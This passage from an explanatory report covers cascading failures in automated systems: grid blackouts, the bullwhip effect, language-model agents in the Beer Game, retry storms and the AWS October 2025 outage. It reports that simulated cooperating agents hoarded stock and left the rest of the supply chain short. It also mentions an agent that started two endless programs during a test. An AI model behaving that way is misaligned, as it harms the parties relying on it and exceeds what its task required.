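Generators disconnect when the voltage gets too high, which protects them from damage. Many of the Spanish generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. When these disconnected, they stopped absorbing it, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Spain lost 355, 727 and 928 megawatts of generation in three steps within 20 seconds. Four seconds after the third loss, all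 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

Lines carrying too little power made this worse, the reverse of 2003, because voltage tends to rise on a lightly loaded line. Load shedding started automatically in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It is meant to correct a shortage of generation, and cutting off customers lightens the load on the lines even more. Spain had shunt reactors, which can lower the voltage, but operators had to connect them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest.

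Shortly before the blackout, operators had also reduced the margin by taking standard steps to calm oscillations in the grid. ENTSO-E reports that these steps worked but raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy. Renewable generators could have helped to control the voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to, and some of the conventional power stations responsible for controlling it appear to have done so badly.

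### What carries over to allocation agents

AI did not cause either blackout. Most of the differences between a parcel network and a grid also make the parcel network safer. Parcels can wait overnight in a trailer, while a grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. A cascade among hubs would probably take hours or days, which is long enough for a person to step in if someone is monitoring the network. Cloud computing is closer to a grid in this respect because a scheduler can move work between servers in seconds.

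Grid operators calculate in advance how losing each line would affect every other line. After a loss, the rules in 2003 gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to reduce the load until the grid could survive another. An allocation agent could make the same check before it closes a hub or fills one up. With five hubs, this takes five short calculations. The agent that closed a hub to raise utilisation to 80% would have needed four, one for each remaining hub, and would have found that losing any of them would overload the other three.

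An agent that can only move load will also run out of useful moves when the hubs have too little spare capacity between them. Every new route then overloads another hub, just as AEP's proposed cut would have left Star-South Canton overloaded. If one of five hubs handling 85 parcels a minute each closes, the other four can cope if the agent turns away 25 of the 425 parcels a minute. But an agent has no reason to turn parcels away if its instructions forbid it or its reward counts only parcels accepted.

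The Iberian case shows why spare capacity should be measured in more than one way. If a hub had plenty of floor space but no forklift drivers, an agent that counted only floor space would keep sending it parcels. The agent might then move drivers from another hub to clear the backlog, leaving the second hub unable to unload its trucks.

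## How ordering errors grow along a supply chain

A shop's mistakes reach its suppliers through its orders. An order usually arrives as a quantity with no explanation, so the supplier's agent cannot tell whether a large order reflects lasting demand, one busy week or a broken scanner. If the agent treats part of the rise as lasting and orders a little extra, its own supplier sees a larger rise than it did. When this happens at each stage, the rise keeps growing along the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

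The term "bullwhip effect" comes from Procter & Gamble. As Chen, Drezner and colleagues recount in *The Bullwhip Effect*, executives there noticed that families bought Pampers at a fairly constant rate, while shops' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more.

### One busy week, four stages up

Suppose a shop sells 100 cases of detergent a week and buys them from a wholesaler, which buys from a distributor, which buys from a factory. An agent at each stage keeps enough goods in stock and on the way to cover two weeks of demand, based on the average of the last five weeks. Then, for one week, customers buy 110 cases.

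The shop's average rises from 100 to 102, so its target rises from 200 to 204. Its agent orders 110 cases to replace those the shop sold and 4 more to reach the new target, 114 in all. The wholesaler's agent, which normally gets an order for 100, follows the same rule. Its average rises by 2.8 and its target by 5.6, so it orders about 120. The increase grows from ten cases sold at the shop to 38 cases by the time it reaches the factory.

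Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the shop's average, the targets fall, and every stage orders less than usual. The table assumes each stage passes on its order in the same week.

| Who places the order | Normal week | Busy week | Five weeks later | Ten weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 100 | 114 | 96 | 100 |
| Wholesaler | 100 | 120 | 89 | 102 |
| Distributor | 100 | 127 | 76 | 107 |
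| Factory (its own production) | 100 | 138 | 56 | 119 |

The factory's production falls further than it rose, although customers never bought fewer than 100 cases. A factory that can make 130 cases a week would fall 8 cases short in the busy week and stand more than half idle five weeks later, even though it has ample capacity for ten more sales.

A false order starts the same process. If a scanner fault had made the shop order 114 cases in an ordinary week, the wholesaler's agent would still have ordered 120.

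### A formula for the growth

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how much a single stage must add when it forecasts with a moving average. They compare variances, a variance being the average squared distance from the mean:

variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Here p is the number of past periods in the average, and L is the lead time, counted so that an order placed at the end of period t arrives at the start of period t + L. With weekly periods and an L of 2, an order placed on Sunday evening arrives on the Monday eight days later.

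The detergent example, where L is 2 and p is 5, shows where the formula comes from. An extra sale first adds 1 + L/p, or 1.4 cases, to the shop's order, then takes L/p, or 0.4 cases, off a later order when the sale drops out of the average. If demand is independent from week to week, the variances of these two effects add up, so the shop's orders have at least 1.4² + 0.4², or 2.12, times the variance of its sales.

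When each stage receives only the orders from the stage below, the ratios multiply, so three stages like this one give 2.12³, or about 9.5. If the shop shares its sales figures and all three stages forecast from them, the formula applies once, with the three lead times added together, and an L of 6 gives 6.28. Sharing the figures removes about a third of the variance at the third stage, but the swings in orders still grow from stage to stage, even though every agent has the same data and follows the same sensible rule.

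A longer average would help more in this case. With ten weeks instead of five, the ratio falls to 1.48 for one stage and about 3.2 for three, without any sharing. Shortening L from 2 to 1 has the same effect, because only the ratio of L to p matters. However, a longer average makes the agent slower to respond to real changes in demand.

The ratio also depends on the forecasting method. Chen and colleagues also examine exponential smoothing, which gives recent weeks more weight than older ones. If a company tunes it to be as accurate as the five-week average, the ratio for one stage is about 2.87 instead of 2.12.

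For simplicity, the proof assumes that demand varies around a steady mean and that a shop with too much stock can send it back for free, which few suppliers would accept. Chen and colleagues report that simulations without free returns gave much the same results. The ratio equals the bound if the target is a simple multiple of the forecast, as in the example. It may be higher if the agent also adjusts its safety stock as its forecast errors change.

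Other causes make real orders swing further. Shops that order by the truckload send their supplier one large order and then nothing for weeks, and price promotions cause a rush followed by a lull. Shortages can be especially damaging because a supplier often divides scarce goods in proportion to orders. Suppose it has 100 cases and two shops each need 60. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 90, it gets the 60 it needs and the other gets 40. Both shops then have a reason to exaggerate in the next shortage, so the orders the supplier receives rise most when it is least able to fill them.

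An agent that never changes its target doesn't cause this growth. The agent at the detergent warehouse has a fixed target of 1,000 cases, so once its stock count is right, each order replaces what customers bought. But that target leaves the warehouse short if demand doubles and overstocked if it halves. Alibaba's agent avoids this problem by recalculating its target from recent demand and forecasts, but that makes it vulnerable to the bullwhip effect.

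### Language-model agents in the Beer Game

In the Beer Game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each decides once a week how many cases of beer to order. The players can't talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case that a player owes but cannot yet deliver costs $1. The players try to minimize the chain's total cost.

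In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to copies of the same language model. They ran a 25-week game 30 times with each of three models. Demand, rules and instructions were the same every time, so all differences between runs came from the agents.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
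|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

The human comparison comes from more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the game in teams. Over 20 weeks, the student teams spent $3,207 on average. In games of the same length, GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142, a third less, and the small Qwen model averaged $728. Older models did far worse than the students, with GPT-4o mini averaging $7,093 and Llama 3.3 70B averaging $11,743.

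Long and colleagues' earlier article reported a saving of up to 67%, for Llama 4 Maverick with improved instructions, shared data and a spending limit. Their later paper adds Qwen, which had an average cost of $652 with shared data and a spending limit, 80% less than the students. The text calls this model Qwen-3 4B but the results table lists Qwen2.5 3B, so it is not entirely clear which model achieved the result.

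On an optimistic reading, language-model agents already run a supply chain at lower cost than people. The earlier article even calls world-class supply chain management a "plug-and-play capability". The highest costs in the table support a more pessimistic reading, since those for GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick are more than twice their averages. In the later paper, Long and colleagues call an agent "practically unviable" if its costs are low on average but its orders are occasionally wild.

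A few very expensive student teams raised the human average. Seven of the 11 teams in the 20-week average spent less than GPT-5 mini did in an average game. The median team spent $1,735, which was less than GPT-5 mini's average but not less than Qwen's.

Long and colleagues excluded the most expensive team, which ran up costs of $208,920, from the average as an anomaly. Including it would have raised the students' average to more than $20,000. Rare disasters are not limited to language models, and none of the 90 runs in the table came close to that team's costs. The 25-week human figures are weaker evidence because only seven teams played that long, and Long and colleagues excluded one of them too. They report an average of $6,739 for the other six, but the costs they list for those teams average $6,239.

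Language models probably can't replace people in experiments that estimate how often human teams fail, although using them would be cheaper. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave language models the tasks from nine published experiments on people, including one with a four-stage supply chain. The models usually reproduced the direction of the effects, but they were much worse at reproducing the spread of people's decisions and the extreme ones, which matter most for rare failures.

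### How differences between runs grow

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns one run, and Long and colleagues measure it with much the same ratio as Zhao and colleagues. To describe the unreliability of the agents, they define a second effect, the agent bullwhip, which concerns differences between repeated runs with the same demand. It has two ratios:

growth up the chain = variance between runs of a stage's order in one week / variance between runs of the order from the stage below in that week

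growth over time = variance between runs of a stage's order next week / variance between runs of its order this week

A ratio above 1 means the runs are diverging. Say the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases in week 15 of three runs, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The wholesaler's orders are four times as far from their mean, so their variance is 16 times as large. If the wholesaler then orders 2, 8 and 14 in week 16, its variance has grown by a factor of 2.25 in a week.

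Long and colleagues plotted the orders from 30 runs with Qwen, the most reliable of the three models. In week 15, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The distributor's orders also differed more between runs in later weeks. An agent that orders two extra cases in week 3 has different stock, backlog and incoming deliveries in week 6, so it faces a different decision.

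This makes the problem hard to notice, because a company runs its supply chain only once and its managers have no other run to compare it with. Orders could look reasonable for two months just by luck.

Some of the spread might have come from the jump in demand from 4 cases to 8. To rule this out, Long and colleagues ran the game again with customers buying exactly 4 cases every week. An agent with a fixed target would soon settle at ordering 4 cases a week. The language-model agents' orders still differed between runs, and the differences again grew over time and further up the chain.

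A simple mathematical model explains why. Each stage orders enough to reach a target of θ weeks of forecast demand, and the forecast gives the latest order a weight of λ. A random amount, different in every run, shifts each target. It stands for whatever makes an agent answer the same question differently. Long and colleagues do not claim that language models calculate their orders this way.

If the random amount raises a target by one case this week and is gone the next, the agent orders one case too many and then one too few. This gives the order twice the variance of the random amount, σ². Each stage further up multiplies the variance by at least:

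Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

This is the same factor that Chen and colleagues found for exponential smoothing, and it is always above 1. Every stage also adds random amounts of its own. At stage k, the variance between runs is therefore at least:

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹)

With a θ of 2 and a λ of 0.2, Γ is about 1.98. If the random amounts have a standard deviation of one case, the standard deviation between runs is 1.4 cases for the retailer's orders and at least 5.4 cases for the factory's. Long and colleagues also prove that in this model the variance at a stage never falls from one week to the next, though it can level off. The retailer's variance doubles after the first week and then stays the same.

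The model assumes the agents' errors are independent, which may be too optimistic. Four copies of one language model could easily overreact to the same shortage in the same week.

### Why a majority vote did not help

A common remedy for an unpredictable model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order. Neither made the orders noticeably more consistent between runs, and extreme orders still occurred. Taking the median answer gave similar results.

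They conclude that the agents lack a stable ordering policy. For example, the models overreact to backlogs or fail to account for goods already on the way, and taking the most common of 100 answers doesn't help if they all share the same mistake. This is probably only part of the explanation, because a model that made the same mistake every time would place the same orders in every run, and the runs would not differ. Some randomness must remain after the vote, perhaps because the answers are spread over many quantities and the most common one wins narrowly. The agents' overreactions then amplify that randomness, much as the mathematical model predicts.

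### Spending limits, shared data and training

The simplest remedy in the study was a spending limit. An agent that runs out of stock may try to place a huge order, which a fixed budget prevents. In the 20-week game, budgets cut Llama 4 Maverick's average costs by 41%, GPT-4o mini's by 39% and GPT-5 mini's by a quarter. They also made Llama's results more consistent, lowering the standard deviation from 46% of the average to 37%. Qwen, which already ordered sensibly without a budget, saved only 3%.

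Sharing data had less predictable effects. Long and colleagues added a coordinating agent that could see the whole chain and pass on information but made no decisions. When it shared the current week's customer demand with all four agents, costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current demand alone. Information about stock and goods in transit, which typically helps people, often made the agents' bullwhip effect worse.

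Long and colleagues trained Qwen by having it play groups of simulated games with random demand. After each group, they compared each order's results with those of the same player's orders in the same week of the other games, then adjusted the model to make the better orders more likely. One shared model learned from all four roles, but each agent still saw only its own stage when it played. The table compares the trained model with the untrained one in 25-week games, with and without a budget. The budget row is calculated from the percentage reductions in the paper.

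| Version of Qwen | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with a budget | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Trained on all four roles | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The budget made Qwen as consistent as training did, with almost no extra effort. In these longer games it saved 22%, far more than the 3% it saved over 20 weeks, presumably because extreme orders have more time to develop. However, Long and colleagues could cap spending at twice the total customer demand because they had written that demand into the game. A company has to guess, and it risks setting a cap so high that it prevents little or so low that it blocks orders customers need. Adding a budget to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

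When the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each had their own model and learned only from their own costs, large differences between runs remained, and average costs were higher than with no training. This matters because the stages of a real supply chain usually belong to different companies, which might each train an agent and keep their cost data private.

Long and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of system-wide cost information, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. They tried basing rewards on the whole chain's costs and on each agent's own costs, and got the best results when each agent's reward depended on its own costs from the current week onwards. Both the successful and the failed training therefore relied on each agent's own costs. The clearest difference is that the successful agents shared one model, which had learned every role. Companies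 might gain a good deal by training a common model together, even if each agent's reward depends only on its own costs.

### How far the Beer Game results reach

The game has one product and one company at each stage, and the factory has an unlimited source of supply. Real agents must divide scarce stock among many customers and products, which gives errors more ways to spread. But people in a real supply chain can phone a customer about a strange order, which the game forbids. Students are also a weak benchmark for professional planners.

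The models tested were mostly small and cheap, and larger ones have appeared since. Better models might avoid the worst orders, since Qwen and GPT-5 mini already did better than GPT-4o mini. In their earlier article, Long and colleagues also report that Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 failed to give their order in the required format more than a quarter of the time. In a live system, an unreadable answer could mean that no order goes out that week.

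Thirty runs are enough to estimate an average, but too few to reliably find rare failures. A failure that occurs in one run in a hundred has a 74% chance of not appearing in 30 runs. The highest costs in the tables are therefore only the worst observed in those runs, and a company that ran the same agents across a thousand products should expect to see higher ones.

### Cooperating agents that hoarded stock

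Simulated agents can also do harm when they are meant to cooperate. In *The Collaboration Paradox*, Dhar (2025) simulated a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer for 150 days, with customers buying about 10 units a day. In the baseline, which used no AI, every company ordered up to a fixed target. Another version gave the manufacturer a "selfish" agent that used only local information and might place a large emergency order after running out. A third followed the principles of vendor-managed inventory, in which a supplier manages its customer's stock as well as its own.

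The first version of the cooperating agents did worse than the fixed targets, though it should have done best. The agents hoarded stock, which left the rest of the chain short. Dhar got good results only after combining two changes: the AI set targets for the whole chain at the start, and a new procedure made the manufacturer send goods to the retailer without waiting for an order.

Dhar presents the hoarding as emergent behaviour of generative AI agents, but the experiments are weak evidence about language models. In the later tests of the final system, parts of the agent's reasoning were scripted. The agent searched a small library for a suitable strategy, and then an ordinary Python function read the settings from the text in place of a language model. A "virtual expert panel" that rated the strategies also followed programmed rules. The remedy also suggests that the problem was not specific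 to language models, since a missing step in the replenishment procedure could make any software hoard stock. The simulation is better read as a warning about procedures that let an agent fill its own warehouse before it supplies the next stage.

### Nike's planning software, 2000–2001

Nike had a failure of this kind in 2000 and 2001, while using conventional software from i2 Technologies to forecast demand and plan production. According to the Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste*, Nike made 5 million pairs of spring shoes for which it had no orders. Meanwhile, popular models such as the Air Force One were in short supply or reached shops late.

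At the end of February 2001, Nike announced that the problems would reduce shoe sales in the quarter by $80 million to $100 million. Its shares fell 19% and i2's fell 22%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *I2 Shares Plunge After Complaint on Product* (2001). Phil Knight, Nike's chief executive, reportedly asked analysts, "This is what we get for $400 million?" The $400 million was roughly the price of a much larger computer project, and Nike later put the cost of the i2 system itself at $10 million.

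Both companies declined to tell the Los Angeles Times exactly what had gone wrong, but other publications reported some of the causes. Staff entered some orders in both the old system and the new one during the changeover, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit*. A factory that receives an order twice cannot easily tell the duplicate from a doubling of demand. CIO's *Nike Rebounds* reports that the forecasting program could not pass its results to the planning program, so employees had to download the data and reload it by hand, as often as once a week. Nike also told CIO that the software was slow and had bugs, and that its planners had too little training before the system went live.

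Nike's case is good evidence that wrong orders in a planning system can lead to millions of unwanted goods, even when employees handle the data every week. Showing the bullwhip effect would also require data on the orders that Nike's factories placed with their own suppliers, but the published accounts cover only Nike's side.

Nike says it had fixed the software faults by November 2000, three months before it warned investors. By then the bad orders had already gone to the factories, and fixing the software did not get rid of the shoes that no customer had ordered. Nike expected to need six to nine months to sell them.

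## How retries and automatic recovery prolong a failure

Nike's bad orders stopped once it fixed the software, but some failures continue after the repair. A program that gets no response from a server usually sends its request again. When thousands of programs do this at once, the repeated requests can keep the server overloaded long after the original fault is gone.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "metastable failure" for an overload that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. Brooker (2021) thought the paper was important but overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew the problem well. Such failures can also occur outside computing, for example when trucks return for missed pickups and take capacity from other shipments.

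### How a three-second surge can become permanent

Suppose a booking server can handle 100 requests a second, in order of arrival, and freight companies' programs normally send it 80 (the numbers are invented). A program that gets no answer within two seconds stops waiting and sends its request again, up to three attempts in total. At the normal load, answers come quickly and no program retries.

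Then demand jumps to 180 requests a second for three seconds, which leaves 240 in the queue. A new request now waits 2.4 seconds, so the program that sent it gives up before the answer comes. The server can't detect this and processes the request anyway.

Once demand returns to 80 requests a second, the server would clear the queue in 12 seconds if there were no retries. With retries, each request soon arrives three times, which raises the load to 240 a second. The queue keeps growing by 140 a second, and the server processes only requests whose senders have stopped waiting.

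While nearly every attempt times out, the load is:

load = new requests × attempts per request

The server can catch up only when this is below its capacity of 100, so new requests have to fall below 100 / 3, or about 33 a second. The server would not catch up on a quiet evening with 40 a second, even though it could easily handle that number on a normal day.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a more general limit, which allows for an overload that also slows the server down:

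safe demand = normal capacity / (largest growth in load × largest loss of capacity)

They found such a slowdown at Twitter, where long queues filled the memory and the servers spent more time clearing it. If the booking server lost a fifth of its capacity this way, the second factor would be 1.25, and safe demand would fall from 33 to about 27.

A company could avoid the problem by always staying below this limit, but it would have to leave two thirds of the server idle. Huang and colleagues observe that operators knowingly exceed the limit because it is much more efficient. In their example, a database can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of common answers, handles 90% of requests, so the company can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

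The limit is cautious, so a server may still recover when demand is above it. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handled an average of 10 requests a second, with demand of 9.5 and up to three retries per request. They raised demand to 20 for 200 seconds, and the queue was still full ten minutes after demand returned to normal. The server recovered quickly when they cut demand to 8, although the formula would require less than 2.5. Presumably the server still answered some requests in time, which kept the load well below the worst case.

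Metastable failures are fairly common. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21, using their judgement where reports were vague, then added the one at Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of these failures, and at least four of 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable. They also describe a database cluster that ran at 10% to 30% of its capacity and recovered by itself after a severe overload, as the formula predicts.

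### When several layers retry

Retries multiply when programs call one another in a chain. Suppose a shop's ordering program calls a freight broker's program, which calls a carrier's, which calls the booking server. If each of these three programs tries its call up to three times, a single order can reach the server 27 times (3 × 3 × 3).

| Attempts that reach the server, per order | Load if every attempt fails, at 80 orders a second | Orders a second below which the server can always recover |
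|---|---|---|
| 1 (no retries) | 80 | 100 |
| 3 (one layer) | 240 | 33 |
| 9 (two layers) | 720 | 11 |
| 27 (three layers) | 2,160 | 3.7 |

An engineer writing for DZone describes such an outage, which began when an inventory service's slowest responses went from 0.2 seconds to 1.2. The order service above it began to time out and tried each request three times, and the software above that retried as well. One customer's click produced between nine and 27 calls, and the inventory service failed. The account is unverified, but the arithmetic is correct, and each team could have considered its own three attempts reasonable.

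AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* therefore advises retrying at only one layer. This limits the load to three attempts per order, but that layer may have to repeat work that already succeeded. For example, if only the shop's program retries, a fault in the last step sends the whole order through the chain again.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The Amazon Web Services outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 lasted about fourteen and a half hours, although engineers repaired the original fault within the first three. All the automation involved was conventional. These details come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, which uses Pacific time.

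DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its address record, which an allocation agent made up of a planner and three enactors keeps up to date. The planner monitors the load balancers, which spread incoming requests across servers, and writes plans that set how much traffic each balancer should get. The enactors, which run in separate zones, then copy the plans into the address record.

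Before an enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. On the night of the outage, one enactor was unusually slow because it had to keep retrying its updates. Meanwhile, the planner wrote many newer plans, and a second enactor applied one of them everywhere and began to delete old plans. At that moment, the slow enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one in DynamoDB's record for Northern Virginia. Its check didn't prevent this because it had run so much earlier that the result was out of date.

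The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which removed every address from the record. It also left every enactor unable to apply another plan. From 11:48 pm, programs that looked up DynamoDB's regional address could not connect. Engineers identified the problem by 12:38 am and had some internal tools working again by 1:15. They restored the record by hand at 2:25.

Amazon EC2 rents out virtual machines that run on AWS's physical servers. Its management software holds a lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. During those hours, leases expired because the software could not renew them. Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new ones on the servers whose leases had expired.

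When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew all the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the overload kept itself going after the missing address record was restored. AWS had no procedure for it. After trying several other measures, engineers began limiting incoming work at 4:14 and restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back in place by 5:28.

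New virtual machines could now start, but many had no network connection. The system that distributes network settings had a large backlog from overnight, and by 6:21 it was distributing them late. Engineers reduced its load, and delays returned to normal at 10:36.

The late settings disrupted the health checks, which test AWS's network load balancers and take faulty ones out of service. New machines went into service before their settings arrived, so they failed the checks although nothing was wrong with them. The software removed them, then put them back if they passed the next check. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more working capacity. Some customers' remaining machines could not carry their load. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am, and at 9:36 am engineers turned off the automatic failover,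 which brought the healthy machines back. They turned it on again at 2:09 pm.

Another recovery mechanism caused problems in Redshift, AWS's data warehouse. Redshift automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired, but EC2 could not start the replacements, so some customers' databases were stuck partway through the change. At 6:45 am, engineers stopped the backlog of replacements from growing. They restored the last databases at 4:05 the next morning, more than 25 hours after repairing the address record.

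Better monitoring could have shortened the outage, but most of the delay came after the alarm. The load balancers had been failing for 82 minutes before the alarm at 6:52, and engineers then needed twice as long to stop the failover. They had to work out which automatic repair was doing the damage and whether they could safely switch it off, which was difficult to decide because the same failover protects customers when a group of data centres actually fails.

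AWS disabled the planner and enactors worldwide and promised to fix the timing fault and add protection against wrong plans before using them again. It said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, and test the lease recovery process that had collapsed. It will also slow the rate at which its network systems accept work, based on the length of the queue. Most of these changes restrict or test how the automation responds to a fault, which is sensible because most of the outage came after the repair.

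### Repairs that work against each other

AWS's health checks and lease renewals were both meant to return the system to normal. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that this is typical. In their account, a metastable failure needs a loop of components in which each one's attempt to stabilise itself can disturb the next. The order and timing of the components' actions largely determine whether the loop does lasting damage.

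At a large gaming platform, a cluster manager kept a set number of servers active and checked for regular signals from each. If a server stopped sending signals, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the others were too overloaded to send their signals, so the manager put them to sleep as well. Servers went to sleep immediately, but their replacements took longer to wake. By the time the replacements were ready, too few other servers were active to share the load, and the replacements stopped sending signals too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling, even after the crashed ones had recovered.

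Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays the sleep command until the replacements are working:

delay before sleep > time to wake a server + time between checks

If a server needs 60 seconds to wake and the manager checks every 10 seconds, the manager has to wait more than 70 seconds. The designers proved that this ends the oscillation in their model, which assumes that servers recover as soon as enough of them are active. The wait also means that a server that really is faulty may keep receiving work for another minute.

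A feedback loop can also pass through a variable that one of the programs doesn't measure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a case in which an air-conditioning unit failed and a server overheated. A thermal manager put the server to sleep to cool it, but the load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work, which heated it again. Each program followed a reasonable rule, but the load balancer had no temperature data. Dispatch software could make the same error by sending more loads to a depot that looked quiet because its forklifts had broken down.

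### When the repairing system is a language-model agent

Evidence about language-model agents in this role is thin. tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, describes an agent that reaches its usage limit, retries, and uses up the rest of its allowance on retries without finishing any work. The blog argues for counting the agent's own loop as another layer of retries and recommends a maximum of two or three retries for the whole chain. If the software beneath the agent already retries three times, the agent shouldn't retry at all. This advice isn't evidence of how often such failures happen, but the reasoning is sound, because an agent that makes three attempts on top of three layers that each make three can cause 81 calls.

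A language model's retries are also harder to count. Ordinary software sends the same request again, which a counter can recognise. If a booking fails, a language-model agent might reword the request, split it in two, or try another tool that reaches the same server. The server then does the extra work, but the retries appear in the log as different requests.

Some of those attempts may have succeeded. If a supplier accepts an order but its confirmation gets lost, a retry could bring a second truckload of goods. Companies usually prevent this by giving each order a number that stays the same when the program retries, so the supplier can ignore the duplicate. A language-model agent that writes the order again from scratch may give it a new number. The supplier's agent would then treat the duplicate as extra demand, which starts the bullwhip effect.

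Slow agents also risk acting on a stale check, as happened at AWS. A language model may take a minute to read the state of an operation and choose a repair, and another agent may make a different repair in that time. Checking the state at the start therefore offers little protection. It is safer for the receiving system to compare versions when it writes the change and to reject any change based on an old version.

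Unlike a fixed retry rule, a language model can read an error message and conclude that another attempt would be pointless. But Shapira and colleagues' agent Ash ended one pointless loop by itself and started two endless programs in another test, so a model's judgement can't replace a limit. At 2:25 on the morning of the outage, AWS's engineers had no procedure for the lease failure and tried several measures before one worked. An agent in their place might have found the solution sooner, or it might have restarted everything at once and sent every server back to the queue.

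### Remedies and their side effects

A *retry budget* limits the extra load that retries can create. *Good retry, bad retry*, an engineer's account of an incident, gives the example of allowing retries up to 10% of successful requests. At the booking server, normal demand of 80 could then never produce more than 88 attempts a second, which is below capacity. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a similar quota in its software for developers, where each retry uses up tokens and successful requests replace them. When nothing succeeds, the tokens run out and retries stop, which relieves an overloaded server. However, some requests fail even though a second attempt would have worked. A budget also can't help if new requests alone exceed capacity.

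Programs can also wait longer before each retry, say one second, then two, then four, which is called exponential backoff. They add a random amount to each wait, called jitter, so that programs that failed together don't all retry together. These delays make customers wait longer. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires both backoff and jitter for every program that calls another over its network.

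Backoff ended the retry storm that Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated because the pauses gave the server time to clear its backlog. But the engineer in *Good retry, bad retry* objects that backoff only delays the extra load. This is true in a long outage. If 80 new requests arrive every second and each makes three attempts, the load eventually reaches 240 attempts per second, however far apart the attempts are. Backoff is therefore most useful in short failures and needs to be combined with a retry budget.

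*Load shedding* means refusing some requests so that the server can answer the rest. Operators used it in over half of the failures that Huang and colleagues studied. Google advises dropping a share of all traffic, retries included, before it reaches the overloaded system. Refusals have to be quick, and callers must not respond to them by retrying at once, or shedding will add to the load. Shedding also turns customers away, and operators often don't know how much to cut, but a company can choose whom to turn away. During the October outage, AWS held back background jobs on Lambda, its service for running small programs, to handle requests from waiting users first.

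Limiting the queue's length sheds load automatically. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received five. Callers waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, a server with room for 150 requests in its queue was still failing half an hour later, while one with room for 35 recovered.

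The reason is that a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so everyone at the back has given up before the server reaches them. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, which is within the five that callers will wait. A good rule is therefore:

queue limit < requests handled per second × seconds that callers will wait

This gives a limit of 50 for the simulated server and 200 for the booking server. But a short queue refuses requests during a brief burst that a longer one could absorb. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to keep new requests and retries in separate queues and serve the new ones first. This should end the failure in their simulation without the long waits of backoff. However, the server must be able to tell retries from new requests, which would be difficult if a language-model agent reworded its request when retrying.

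A *circuit breaker* stops a program from calling a server after repeated failures. After a set time, it lets a few requests through as a test and allows normal traffic again if they succeed. Blocking calls removes the program's load from the server, but it can also cut off a server that is still partly working. If a booking server fails for one port and works for nine others, a simple breaker may block all ten. According to Nextpoint's summary of Amazon's guidance, Brooker argues that breakers are hard to test because they make a system switch between two modes, and Amazon prefers retry budgets.

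A circuit breaker on an allocation agent can also move the overload elsewhere. An agent that can no longer book with one carrier will probably try the next, and if every agent's breaker opens in the same minute, the second carrier receives all their requests at once.

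## How many agents overload a resource they share

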